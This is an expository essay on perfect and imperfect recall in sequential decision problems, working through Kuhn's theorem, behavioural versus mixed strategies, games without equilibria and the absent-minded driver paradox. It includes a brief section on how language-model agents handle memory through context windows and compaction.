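# Perfect and Imperfect Recall in Sequential Decisions, and What They Mean for AI Agents with Limited Memory

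## What it means for an agent to remember or forget

In decision theory and game theory, an agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it still knows everything it knew and did before. If it has lost any of this, it has imperfect recall. Theorists who study sequential decisions usually assume perfect recall, often without saying so, although people, organisations and computer programs all forget.

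A traveller rings the station at noon and learns which of two platforms the last train home will leave from. The platforms are so far apart that anyone who waits at the wrong one misses the train. She can take a taxi at once or wait for the train, and she has nothing to write on. By evening she still remembers that she rang and that she chose to wait, but she has forgotten the platform number, so she has to pick a platform knowing less than she knew at noon.

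### The decision tree

Game theorists represent such a problem as a decision tree, a diagram of every possible course of events. It has points where the agent chooses, points where the outcome is random, and payoffs at the ends, which are numbers for how good each ending is for the agent. The traveller's tree starts with a chance event that selects platform 1 or platform 2, each with probability one half. She hears the number and chooses between taking the taxi and waiting. The taxi gets her home but costs money, so its payoff is 2. If she waits, she picks a platform in the evening and gets 4 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one.

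Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) put this into symbols in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A history *h* is a sequence of actions by the agent or by chance. The empty history ∅ is the start, before anything has happened. *H* is the set of all histories, and *Z* is the set of those that cannot continue. A function *u* gives each history in *Z* a payoff. Chance moves after the histories in a set *C*, with fixed probabilities, and the agent moves after the remaining histories, *D* = *H* − *Z* − *C*.

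What the agent knows enters through information sets. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them, and every point in *D* belongs to exactly one such group. The traveller has three information sets:

- *d*₁ contains only the history (platform 1).
- *d*₂ contains only (platform 2).
- *d*₃ contains both (platform 1, wait) and (platform 2, wait).

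The agent must have the same actions available at every point of an information set, since otherwise it could work out its position from its options.

Dividing *D* up in this way means that if the agent at one point cannot rule out being at another, then at the other point it cannot rule out being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that this excludes the familiar situation of a driver who would recognise the first junction but, at the second, wonders whether it is the first.

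A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one action for each information set. Formally it is a function *f* from decision points to actions, with *f*(*h*) = *f*(*h′*) whenever *h* and *h′* lie in the same information set. It covers even the points that the agent will never reach if it follows the plan. (An agent can also choose at random, either once before the start, with a mixed strategy, or afresh at each decision, with a behavioural one.) The expected payoff of a plan is the average of the payoffs at the ends, each weighted by the probability that the plan leads there:

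*U*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *f*) · *u*(*z*), summed over all *z* in *Z*.

With two actions at each of three information sets, the traveller has eight pure strategies.

| On hearing "1" | On hearing "2" | In the evening | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | taxi | either platform | 2 |
| wait | wait | either platform | ½·4 + ½·0 = 2 |
| wait | taxi | platform 1 | ½·4 + ½·2 = 3 |
| taxi | wait | platform 2 | ½·2 + ½·4 = 3 |
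| wait | taxi | platform 2 | ½·0 + ½·2 = 1 |
| taxi | wait | platform 1 | ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 |

Her best plans treat the two phone messages differently. Suppose she decides in advance to wait if she hears "1" and take the taxi if she hears "2". In the evening she doesn't remember the number, but she is still in town, so it must have been 1. Her plan partly makes up for the lost memory, but if she could remember the number, she could wait in both cases and collect 4 every time.

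A written note would also have solved her problem. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such external aids, so they don't have to consider how much memory is worth acquiring.

### Perfect recall and perfect information

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger quote his explanation that under perfect recall, the rules let each player remember what he knew at his earlier moves and "all of his choices" at those moves.

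Piccione and Rubinstein define this precisely using the agent's experience. The experience at a decision point *h*, written exp(*h*), is the sequence of information sets the agent has reached and actions it has taken along *h*, ending with the information set that contains *h*. A decision problem has perfect recall if exp(*h*) = exp(*h′*) whenever two decision points *h* and *h′* are in the same information set. Otherwise it has imperfect recall.

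To see why this is the right test, suppose the agent writes down everything it has known and done in a diary. If two points in an information set had different diaries, the agent could tell them apart by reading. By definition it cannot, so it must have lost part of the diary. The traveller's diary in the evening should read (*d*₁, wait, *d*₃) in one case and (*d*₂, wait, *d*₃) in the other. These differ, so she has imperfect recall.

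The economist Reinhard Selten gave another definition of perfect recall in 1975. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, consider it closer to the intuitive idea. It requires that if two points *x* and *y* lie in the same information set, and the agent made an earlier decision on the way to *x*, then on the way to *y* it passed through the same earlier information set and took the same action there. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the known definitions are equivalent, even for trees that never end or that offer a continuum of actions.

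Perfect information is a much stronger condition than perfect recall. A decision problem has perfect information if every information set contains a single point, so the agent always knows exactly where in the tree it is. Suppose a card player sees her own card but not her opponent's, and bets over several rounds. She lacks perfect information, because each of her information sets contains one point for every card the opponent might hold. But at all of those points she holds the same card, has seen the same bets and has made the same choices. Her experience is therefore the same at each point, so she can still have perfect recall. She loses it if by the third round she has forgotten how she bet in the first. Perfect information without perfect recall is impossible, because an information set with only one point cannot contain two different experiences.

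### Three kinds of forgetting

The traveller forgets something she knew. Piccione and Rubinstein treat this as the standard case of imperfect recall, in which an agent learns the outcome of a chance event but no longer knows it when making a later decision.

An agent can also forget what it did. Suppose someone chooses a password, L or R, and later has to type it again. The payoff is 1 for typing L both times, 2 for typing R both times, and 0 for a mismatch. At the second step he knows that he chose a password but not which one. The information set *d*₂ therefore contains the histories (L) and (R), whose experiences (*d*₁, L, *d*₂) and (*d*₁, R, *d*₂) differ, so he has imperfect recall. He can still get the maximum payoff by planning to type R both times and following that plan, because he remembers the plan even though he has forgotten his action. A decision tree cannot represent an agent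 who forgets the plan as well, and Piccione and Rubinstein include partial recall of one's own strategy among the topics that need a new framework.

An agent is absentminded when one course of events passes through the same information set more than once, so that the agent forgets whether it has acted at all. Suppose a patient goes to the medicine cabinet twice a day and should take exactly one tablet. Each time, she cannot tell whether this is the first visit or the second, so all her decision points lie in one information set *d*. At the first visit her experience is (*d*), and at the second it is (*d*, take, *d*) or (*d*, leave, *d*). Her only pure strategies are "take", which gives her two tablets, and "leave", which gives her none. Piccione and Rubinstein's own example is a driver who cannot tell the first exit of a highway from the second.

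Kuhn's original definition of a game excluded such cases by requiring that no course of events meet an information set twice. As Hillas and Kvasov recount, John Isbell dropped the requirement in 1957, which left three classes of games, each wider than the last: those with perfect recall, those that merely satisfy Kuhn's requirement, and those that may violate it. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework rules out absentmindedness, and they defend this by asking why I should regard a course of events as possible if I can prevent it. The patient at the cabinet thinks it possible that today's course is "take, then leave". On their view, she could rule that out by declining to take a tablet. But she may have already taken one this morning, and declining now would not undo that.

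Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, arrived at a similar division from the other direction, by taking perfect recall apart. It amounts to three properties: the agent's information sets have a proper order in time, the agent does not forget what it knew, and it does not forget what it did. The properties are independent, so one can fail while the others hold. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, spell them out:

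- **Order.** "Earlier" and "later" have an unambiguous meaning for the agent's information sets. In particular, no information set comes after itself, as the patient's does.
- **Knowledge.** Any ending that the agent could exclude at an earlier information set stays excluded at later ones. At noon the traveller who hears "1" can exclude every ending in which the train leaves from platform 2. By evening those endings are open again.
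- **Actions.** The agent could not divide its information sets any further by consulting its own past choices. The man with the password could.

An agent's information sets can lack a fixed order even without absentmindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's trees, chance decides which of two information sets the agent reaches first. For example, a guard might check two doors in an order set by a coin toss, without knowing at either door whether she has already checked the other. She never reaches the same information set twice, but which one she reaches first depends on the toss.

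This matters for whether a rational agent could have imperfect recall. In an earlier working paper, *Perfect Recall*, Ritzberger argues that rationality does not guarantee the ordering, but that given the ordering, one can argue that the rest of perfect recall follows from rationality. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger say more bluntly that a game without perfect recall in a sense fails to capture rational behaviour. Piccione and Rubinstein treat forgetting as a constraint under which the agent has to do its best. Their approach seems the better starting point for the traveller, who reasons perfectly well with what she still remembers.

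### Who or what forgets

The same tree can describe quite different agents. The obvious one is a single mind with a poor memory. Piccione and Rubinstein add a mind that remembers well but infers poorly. A driver may fail to realise that he is at the 17th exit because he has forgotten the 16th, or because he cannot work out the number even though he perfectly remembers every exit he has passed. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different moments, but cannot talk to one another or need simple instructions. No member forgets anything, yet the organisation as a whole acts at one moment without information that it had at another. Researchers still use this reading. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they model a team that cannot communicate as one "meta-player" with imperfect recall.

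Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that information sets conflate the information players receive under the rules of a game with what they remember, and that theorists should keep the two separate. In a friendly game of chess, nobody writes down the moves, so a player has only her memory of them. On an online platform, the full list of moves stays on the screen, so the same player can look up earlier moves even though her memory is no better.

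Battigalli and Generoso describe memory separately from any game, as a rule that maps what an agent has observed to the set of records it still considers possible. Suppose an agent observes a string of up to three digits, each 0 or 1, and remembers only the last digit and the length of the string. After observing 0, 0, 1, it considers four strings possible: 001, 011, 101 and 111. If it also forgets the length, 1, 01 and 11 become possible too, for a total of seven. The agent is then absentminded, because it cannot distinguish the record 1 from 11, which may follow it. Battigalli and Generoso prove that some combination of incoming information and memory can generate any division into information sets, including absentminded ones. Different combinations can produce the same division, so the game tree alone does not show whether the division results from the agent's memory or from the information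 it receives.

### What a language-model agent is

A language-model agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called a harness. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the agent works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. Each request stands alone, so the model has access to earlier steps only through what the harness sends again. The context window limits how much text the model can read when it produces its next output, and that output also counts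 towards the limit. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a window of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude Opus 5.5, or about 2,500 pages by its own conversion rate. Long tasks can exceed even that. Codex then uses compaction, replacing earlier parts of the record with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that can also fetch old entries from a complete log kept outside the window. Without such a log, the agent loses whatever compaction leaves out.

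## Choosing at random with and without recall

An agent can randomise its choices in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws one pure strategy at random before the start and follows it to the end. With a behavioural strategy, it fixes a probability for each action at each information set and draws an action independently each time it reaches one.

The traveller has eight pure strategies, so a mixed strategy for her is a list of eight probabilities. A behavioural strategy needs only three: the probability of waiting after each of the two messages, and the probability of picking platform 1 in the evening. With twenty yes-or-no decisions, a mixed strategy needs over a million probabilities, while a behavioural strategy needs twenty. This is partly why behavioural strategies are popular. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, notes that they often make a game easier to solve,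 and that they suit a team whose members can neither agree on a common plan before each play nor talk during it, since such a team cannot carry out a mixed strategy.

### Kuhn's theorem

Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to each ending with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Kuhn's theorem, published in 1953, shows that every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behavioural strategy.

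The proof works because an agent that remembers its past actions can make its next draw depend on them. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, sets it out in full. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of the agent's own actions leads to any given information set. For an action *a* at that set, let *r*(*a*) be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to pure strategies containing *a* and all of the agent's own actions on the way to it. Let *a*⁻ be the agent's action just before *a*. The behavioural strategy chooses *a* with probability

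*b*(*a*) = *r*(*a*) / *r*(*a*⁻),

or simply *r*(*a*) if *a* is the agent's first action. (If *r*(*a*⁻) is 0, the agent never gets that far and any probabilities will do.) Along a path with three actions, the product of these probabilities is *r*(*a*₁) · *r*(*a*₂)/*r*(*a*₁) · *r*(*a*₃)/*r*(*a*₂). Everything cancels except *r*(*a*₃), which is the probability under the mixed strategy.

Suppose an agent picks L or R and then, remembering its pick, chooses l or r. Its mixed strategy gives probability ½ to "L, then l", ¼ to "L, then r" and ¼ to "R, then r". The equivalent behavioural strategy picks L with probability ¾. After L it chooses l with probability ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔, and after R it always chooses r. "L, then l" therefore has probability ¾ · ⅔ = ½, the same as under the mixed strategy. The agent can use different odds after L and after R only because it remembers which one it picked.

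Converting a behavioural strategy into a mixed one is easier. The agent makes all its draws in advance, one for each information set, and treats the results as its plan. This requires only that no course of events reach the same information set twice.

Perfect recall is also necessary for Kuhn's theorem. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, credit Kuhn with this converse too and note that most textbooks omit it, but Thompson had already proved it in his January 1952 memorandum. The traveller's case shows why. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between her two best plans, "wait only on hearing 1, then go to platform 1" and "wait only on hearing 2, then go to platform 2". She never ends up on the wrong platform, and her expected payoff is 3. A behavioural strategy with the same frequencies would have her wait half the time after either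 message and choose a platform by a separate coin toss in the evening. She would then miss the train half the times she waits, and her expected payoff would fall to 2.

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) extends both directions of the theorem well beyond small trees, to players who choose from a continuum of actions in an order that isn't fixed beforehand. When players are unaware that some actions exist, Foo and Schipper need an extra condition to stop them from inventing a false past that would explain how they got where they are.

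### A game of matching and guessing

The traveller doesn't need a coin, since either of her best plans gives her 3 without one. An agent with an opponent may need to be unpredictable, and forgetting can then greatly reduce its payoff.

Suppose an agent picks L or R, forgets which, and then picks l or r. An opponent who sees neither choice guesses left or right. The agent scores 1 if its two choices match and the opponent guesses the other side, and 0 otherwise. The opponent tries to minimize the agent's score.

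With a mixed strategy, the agent tosses a fair coin in advance between "L, then l" and "R, then r". Its choices always match, and if the opponent guesses left with probability *g*, the expected score is

½(1 − *g*) + ½*g* = ½,

whatever *g* is. No strategy can guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses by a fair coin is right about half of all matches.

With a behavioural strategy, the agent picks L with probability *p* and l with probability *q*. It has forgotten its first choice, so *q* cannot depend on it. The expected score is

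*pq*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*g*.

The opponent can guess the side on which the agent's two choices are more likely to match, so the agent's chance of success is the smaller of *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Their product is *p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*). Since *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are each at most ¼, the product is at most 1/16, so the two numbers cannot both exceed ¼. The agent can therefore guarantee at most a ¼ chance of success, which it gets from two fair, independent draws. Half of its attempts then fail because its own choices don't match.

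Whether a forgetful agent is entitled to the advance coin toss is debatable. To follow the mixed strategy, it has to remember at the second choice how the coin fell, and anyone who remembers that also knows whether the first choice was L or R. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) leaves out mixed strategies because they "would imply a form of memory". In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham also regard behavioural strategies as the more natural choice. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (2022), Halpern and Pass instead assume that a player randomises at the outset, commits to the result and remembers it. This assumption is easy to defend for a team, because a coach can toss the coin in the dressing room and tell everyone the plan. For a single person who forgets L or R within a minute, it seems to restore the memory that the game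 rules out.

### When an agent on its own should randomise

When there is no opponent, a mixed strategy never beats the best pure strategy, because its expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies. This argument doesn't cover behavioural strategies, but Isbell showed in 1957 that, without absentmindedness, for every behavioural strategy some pure strategy does at least as well.

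Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. Take any information set *X*, and hold fixed what the agent does everywhere else. Without absentmindedness, a course of events passes through *X* at most once, so the probability of any ending contains at most one factor that depends on the draw at *X*. The expected payoff therefore has the form

γ + Σ *b*(*a*) · γₐ, summed over the actions *a* at *X*,

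where *b*(*a*) is the probability of choosing *a* at *X*, and neither γ nor the numbers γₐ depend on the draw there. The sum is a weighted average of the γₐ, so moving all the weight to an action with the highest γₐ cannot lower it. Doing this at each information set in turn leaves a pure strategy at least as good as the original.

For the traveller, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the probabilities of waiting after "1" and after "2", and *s* the probability of choosing platform 1. Her expected payoff is

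2 − *w*₁ − *w*₂ + 2*w*₁*s* + 2*w*₂(1 − *s*).

None of the three numbers is squared, so the payoff is linear in each one with the other two fixed. If all three start at ½, the payoff is 2. Because *w*₁ equals *w*₂, the platform makes no difference, so she can set *s* = 1 without changing the payoff. The payoff is then 2 + *w*₁ − *w*₂, which is highest when she always waits after "1" and never after "2". This is her pure plan, which is worth 3.

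The proof breaks down for the patient at the medicine cabinet, who visits twice, cannot tell the visits apart, and should take exactly one tablet. Let her payoff be 1 if she succeeds and 0 otherwise. If she takes a tablet with probability *p* at each visit, her expected payoff is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

She uses the same *p* at both visits, so her expected payoff contains a *p*² term and its graph is a curve that peaks in the middle. Both pure strategies give her 0, while tossing a coin at each visit gives her ½ on average. A mixed strategy doesn't help her, because whichever pure strategy she draws, she does the same thing at both visits and gets 0.

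Piccione and Rubinstein prove that any tree with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomising strictly better than any pure strategy. In such a tree, some path passes through the same information set twice. The agent always has at least two actions there, so some ending requires it to act differently on the two occasions. If that ending has a payoff of 1 and all others 0, no pure strategy can reach it, but a behavioural strategy that gives every action some chance will reach it with positive probability. Other payoffs on the same tree may make randomising pointless. For example, if the patient needs two tablets, she should take one each time. But the absentminded driver needs a random plan, and an agent without memory may need one too if it keeps meeting the same observation in an ongoing task.

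Halpern and Pass set out which of the equivalences between mixed and behavioural strategies survive:

| The player's memory | Does every mixed strategy have a behavioural equivalent? | Does every behavioural strategy have a mixed equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | yes | yes |
| Imperfect recall without absentmindedness | not always | yes |
| Absentmindedness | not always | not always |

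### Games without an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has one in mixed strategies. If all players have perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem implies that this equilibrium has an equivalent in behavioural strategies. Without perfect recall, a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

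The matching-and-guessing game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Whatever the opponent's guessing probability *g*, the agent can get at least ½ by always matching on the side that the opponent guesses less often. But whatever behavioural strategy the agent uses, the opponent can hold it to ¼ or less. In an equilibrium the agent would therefore have to score both at least ½ and at most ¼, which is impossible.

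The standard counterexample comes from Wichardt (2008), *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. The problem was known earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein trace it to Isbell and Kuhn, and Lambert and colleagues mention an informal example by Başar and Olsder from 1999. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) writes out Wichardt's payoffs as a formula. His game is of the same kind, with harsher stakes: the agent gets 1 if its choices match and the opponent guesses wrong, −1 if they match and the opponent guesses right, and −5 if they don't match. The opponent's payoff is the negative of the agent's.

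If the opponent guesses left with probability *g*, the agent gets 1 − 2*g* from matching on the left and 2*g* − 1 from matching on the right. One of these is at least 0, and the agent can always choose that side, so it must get at least 0 in any equilibrium. But the opponent can guess the side on which the agent matches more often, and the agent then avoids a negative payoff only if it never mismatches and matches equally often on each side. With independent draws, the agent never mismatches only if it always chooses left or always chooses right, and then all its matches are on one side. So there is no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

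Two fair draws would give the agent −2.5 on average. If it can't coordinate its draws, the best it can guarantee is −1, by always choosing the same side even though the opponent can guess it. A forgetful agent in this game therefore does better by being completely predictable than by randomising without coordination, although a single coin toss in advance would guarantee it 0.

Nash's argument fails here because it requires any blend of two best replies to the same opponent strategy to be a best reply too. This holds for mixed strategies but can fail for behavioural ones. In Wichardt's game, when the opponent guesses by flipping a fair coin, "always left" and "always right" both give the agent 0, the most it can get, but the behavioural strategy halfway between them gives −2.5. The payoff is linear in *p* and in *q* separately, but it contains the product *pq*, so it isn't linear when both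 change together.

Some games with imperfect recall have an equilibrium in behavioural strategies, though deciding whether a given game has one is computationally hard. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a sufficient condition, based on a version of the game in which the players forget nothing. If that version has an equilibrium in which the players behave identically at all the points they would confuse in the original game, the same strategies are an equilibrium of the original game, because forgetting gives a player no extra options.

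With absentmindedness, even one probability can cause trouble. In a game devised by Lambert and colleagues, a policeman is chasing an absentminded driver on a highway with two exits. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the exits, and a camera at the second exit gives her away if she leaves there. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if not. If she continues with probability *c* at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability *w*, her expected payoff is

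*c*²*w* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*).

As a function of *c*, this payoff curves the opposite way from the patient's, so her best reply is either always to continue or always to exit. But the policeman's best reply to either is to wait where she is heading, and then she would rather switch to the other. So there is again no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The driver could solve her problem by tossing a coin before she sets out, and the patient does better by tossing one at each visit. Isbell found a game in which neither kind of randomness is enough. Nash's theorem still guarantees mixed strategies from which no player can gain by switching to another mixed strategy, but an absentminded player may gain by switching to a behavioural one. Isbell's remedy was to let a player draw a behavioural strategy at random and then randomise again at each decision as that strategy prescribes. There are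 infinitely many behavioural strategies, but as Halpern and Pass note, a 1988 proof by Alpern implies that in any finite game a player never needs to mix over more than a fixed, finite number of them.

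## Why a forgetful agent may want to change its plan

So far, plans have been compared from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet started. An agent can also reconsider its plan along the way. People usually abandon a plan because they learned something unexpected or now want something else. An agent with imperfect recall may want to abandon even its best plan without learning anything unexpected or changing what it wants.

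A plan is ex ante optimal if no other plan has a higher expected payoff as judged before the first decision. It is time consistent if the agent would not want to replace it at any information set it reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein make this precise by letting the agent, at an information set *X*, compare its behavioural strategy *b* with every alternative *b′* for the rest of the problem. The strategy is time consistent if, at every *X* that it reaches with positive probability and for every *b′*,

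Σ *μ*(*h*) · *U*(*b* | *h*) ≥ Σ *μ*(*h*) · *U*(*b′* | *h*), summed over the histories *h* in *X*.

Here *U*(*b* | *h*) is the expected payoff of following *b* from *h* onwards, and *μ*(*h*) is the probability the agent assigns to being at *h*. Piccione and Rubinstein take *μ*(*h*) to be the share of the agent's visits to *X* that would occur at *h* if it faced the problem repeatedly and always followed *b*.

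With perfect recall, a plan is ex ante optimal exactly when it is time consistent. To see why, suppose the agent reaches *X* and finds a better way to continue. Its expected payoff before the start was

(contribution of the courses of events that miss *X*) + (probability of reaching *X*) · (expected payoff from *X* onwards),

and the discovery raises only the last factor. An agent with perfect recall can reach the information sets that follow *X* only by way of *X*. It could therefore have written the improvement into its original plan without changing anything elsewhere, so the original plan was not the best one. Conversely, the agent's plan has no influence on how often it reaches its very first decisions, so a plan that is best at each of those is best overall.

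### A forgotten branch

An agent that forgets something it knew can break this rule. Suppose the agent starts in branch one or branch two with equal probability. It sees which branch it is in, and can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the branch and has to choose left or right. Left gives 3 in branch one, right gives 4 in branch two, and the other two combinations give 0.

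The best plan is to stop in branch one, but to go on in branch two and choose right. This plan is worth ½·2 + ½·4 = 3. Going on only in branch one and then choosing left is worth 2.5, and no other pure strategy is worth more than 2.

Suppose the agent is in branch one. Its plan would give it 2, but going on and choosing left would give it 3. The best plan is therefore not time consistent, and neither is any other plan. In branch one, the agent would keep a plan only if it goes on and always chooses left, and in branch two only if it goes on and always chooses right. No plan can do both, because the choices between left and right in the two branches belong to the same information set.

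The agent may not be able to act on its wish. It can go on, but by the time it chooses between left and right, it has forgotten which branch it is on. If it still has the original plan in mind, it will choose right and get 0. It gets 3 only if it remembers that it changed the plan to "left", and the change then works like a written note that it is on branch one. An agent that could do this would average ½·3 + ½·4 = 3.5, as much as with perfect recall.

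The game theorist Pierpaolo Battigalli objected along these lines, asking how the agent could plan to change its behaviour at a point where it cannot observe that it has departed from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply with a battlefield example. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe the position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember its conclusion. Such cases are common, but if the order gets through, the artillery officer has information that he lacks in the decision tree. It seems more natural to draw a different tree than to call the original plan inconsistent.

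Some kinds of forgetting give an agent no reason to change its best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that ex ante optimal and time-consistent plans still coincide if there is no absentmindedness and one further condition holds: whenever a chance event separates two points in the same information set, the agent has passed through the same information sets on the way to both. The man who forgets which password he chose meets this condition because his problem involves no chance events, so he never has a reason to change his best plan.

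A poor plan can also be time consistent. Suppose the guard who checks two doors in random order, without knowing which comes first, can end her round at either one. She gets 3 for stopping at the first door she reaches, 0 for stopping at the second, and 2 for checking both without stopping. Her best plan is to stop wherever she is, which is worth 3. But if she plans never to stop, half of the doors she stands at are the second of the night, so stopping now would be worth only ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5. That is less than the 2 she gets by continuing, so she keeps the worse plan. If she had planned to stop, she would only ever stand at first doors, and she would correctly value stopping at 3.

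### The absent-minded driver

With absentmindedness, both failures can occur in the same problem. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man sits in a bar and plans his drive home on the highway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

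Suppose first that he has no way to randomise. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting now would therefore be worth ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing, so he wants to exit. But if he exits whenever he reaches an exit, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first exit and he should continue. The same reasoning can then repeat indefinitely.

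Randomising helps him, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. On 900 trips with this plan, he would on average take the first exit 300 times, get home 200 times and end up at the motel 400 times, for a total of 1,200.

On those 900 trips he arrives at an exit 1,500 times, 900 times at the first and 600 times at the second. So when he finds himself at an exit, he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Write *α* for this probability, and suppose he can now choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is

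*α*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *α*)(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = (7*α* − 3)/(6*α*). With *α* = 0.6 this is 1/3, so he now wants to continue half as often as he planned. By his own calculation the old plan is worth 1.6 from here and the new one 1.8. He has learned nothing, because he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, and he still wants to get home as much as he did then. He would be content with his plan only if he were certain of being at the first exit, and that would be an odd belief for someone who passes it on two trips out of three.

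The driver will not want to change his plan only if *α* is consistent with *p*. If he continues with probability *p*, he reaches the second exit on average *p* times for every visit to the first, so *α* = 1/(1 + *p*). Putting this into the formula for the best *p* gives *p* = (4 − 3*p*)/6, or *p* = 4/9. The only time-consistent plan is therefore to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 of the plan he started with.

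### What the driver can control

Piccione and Rubinstein suggested one solution themselves. Economists often treat a person whose wishes change over time as a series of selves, each of which chooses its own action and takes the choices of the others as given. The usual version has one self for each information set, while Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach has one for each visit to an information set. The driver at an exit therefore assumes that his self at the other exit will follow the original plan whatever he does now.

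Suppose the twin exits with probability 1/3, as planned. If the driver exits now, he expects 0.6·0 + 0.4·4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first exit, he expects 2, because the twin then exits for 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise drives on for 1. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. His expected payoff from continuing is therefore 0.6·2 + 0.4·1 = 8/5, the same as from exiting, so he has no reason to change his plan. Continuing gains him 2 at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second, but these balance because he visits the first exit three times for every two visits to the second.

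Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal behavioural strategy passes this test. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to take one action at all the positions it can't tell apart. Its expected payoff, judged from the start, changes by the sum of the effects at each visit, weighted by how often that visit occurs. If the plan is optimal, no such change can help, so changing the action at a single visit, without knowing which visit it is, can't help on average either.

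A plan that is not optimal can also pass the test, as the plan worth 2.5 does in the forgotten-branch example. If the agent expects to choose left later, it should go on in branch one and stop in branch two, and if it does that, left is the right choice. No single change improves the plan, but changing all three choices together would raise its value to 3.

The journal that published Piccione and Rubinstein's article printed several replies in the same volume. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, find no paradox or inconsistency. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the tree breaks basic rules of modelling, because an information set should never contain two decision points on one path. Joseph Halpern and Battigalli proposed their own versions of time consistency. All four replies support the original plan, but they differ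 about what the driver can control at an exit:

| Approach | What the driver can set at an exit | Probability of exiting |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | his action here and at any later exit | 5/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | his action here only | 1/3 |
| Gilboa | his action here only, while a separate agent acts at the other exit | 1/3 |
| Halpern | the whole plan, but only on his first arrival at an exit | 1/3 |
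| Battigalli | his action here, and any decisions that his plan would never lead to | 1/3 |

Aumann and colleagues reason in the same way as the modified multiself approach, but they regard this as the only correct analysis. *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) summarises their argument as two premises. The first is that a driver at one exit can determine his action only at that exit. The second is that whatever reasoning applies at one exit also applies at the other. A driver who calculates as if his new choice of *p* will also determine his action at the next exit violates the first premise. He may well exit with the same probability there, but he will do so because he goes through the same reasoning again.

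Gilboa splits the driver into two agents with the same payoffs. Chance decides which of them acts first, and neither knows the outcome. If they continue with probabilities *a* and *b*, each expects 2*a* + 2*b* − 3*ab*. When *b* = 2/3, the value of *a* makes no difference, so it is an equilibrium for both to continue with probability 2/3, and the only one in which they behave alike. But if one agent always exits and the other always continues, they average 2, because they get home whenever the one who continues acts first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that no strategy gives the original driver 2, so Gilboa has changed the problem. They also doubt that anyone on a highway would think of himself as two people who take each other's behaviour as given.

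In Halpern's version, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, the driver can revise his plan only the first time he comes to an exit. He can then treat any revision as happening at the first exit, where *α* = 1 and the calculation is the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should rule out the second exit when he has reviewed the plan and is happy with it, even if he could perhaps infer from a wish to change it that this must be his first chance to do so. Elsewhere in his paper, Halpern proposes a richer model that explicitly represents what an agent knows about its own strategy.

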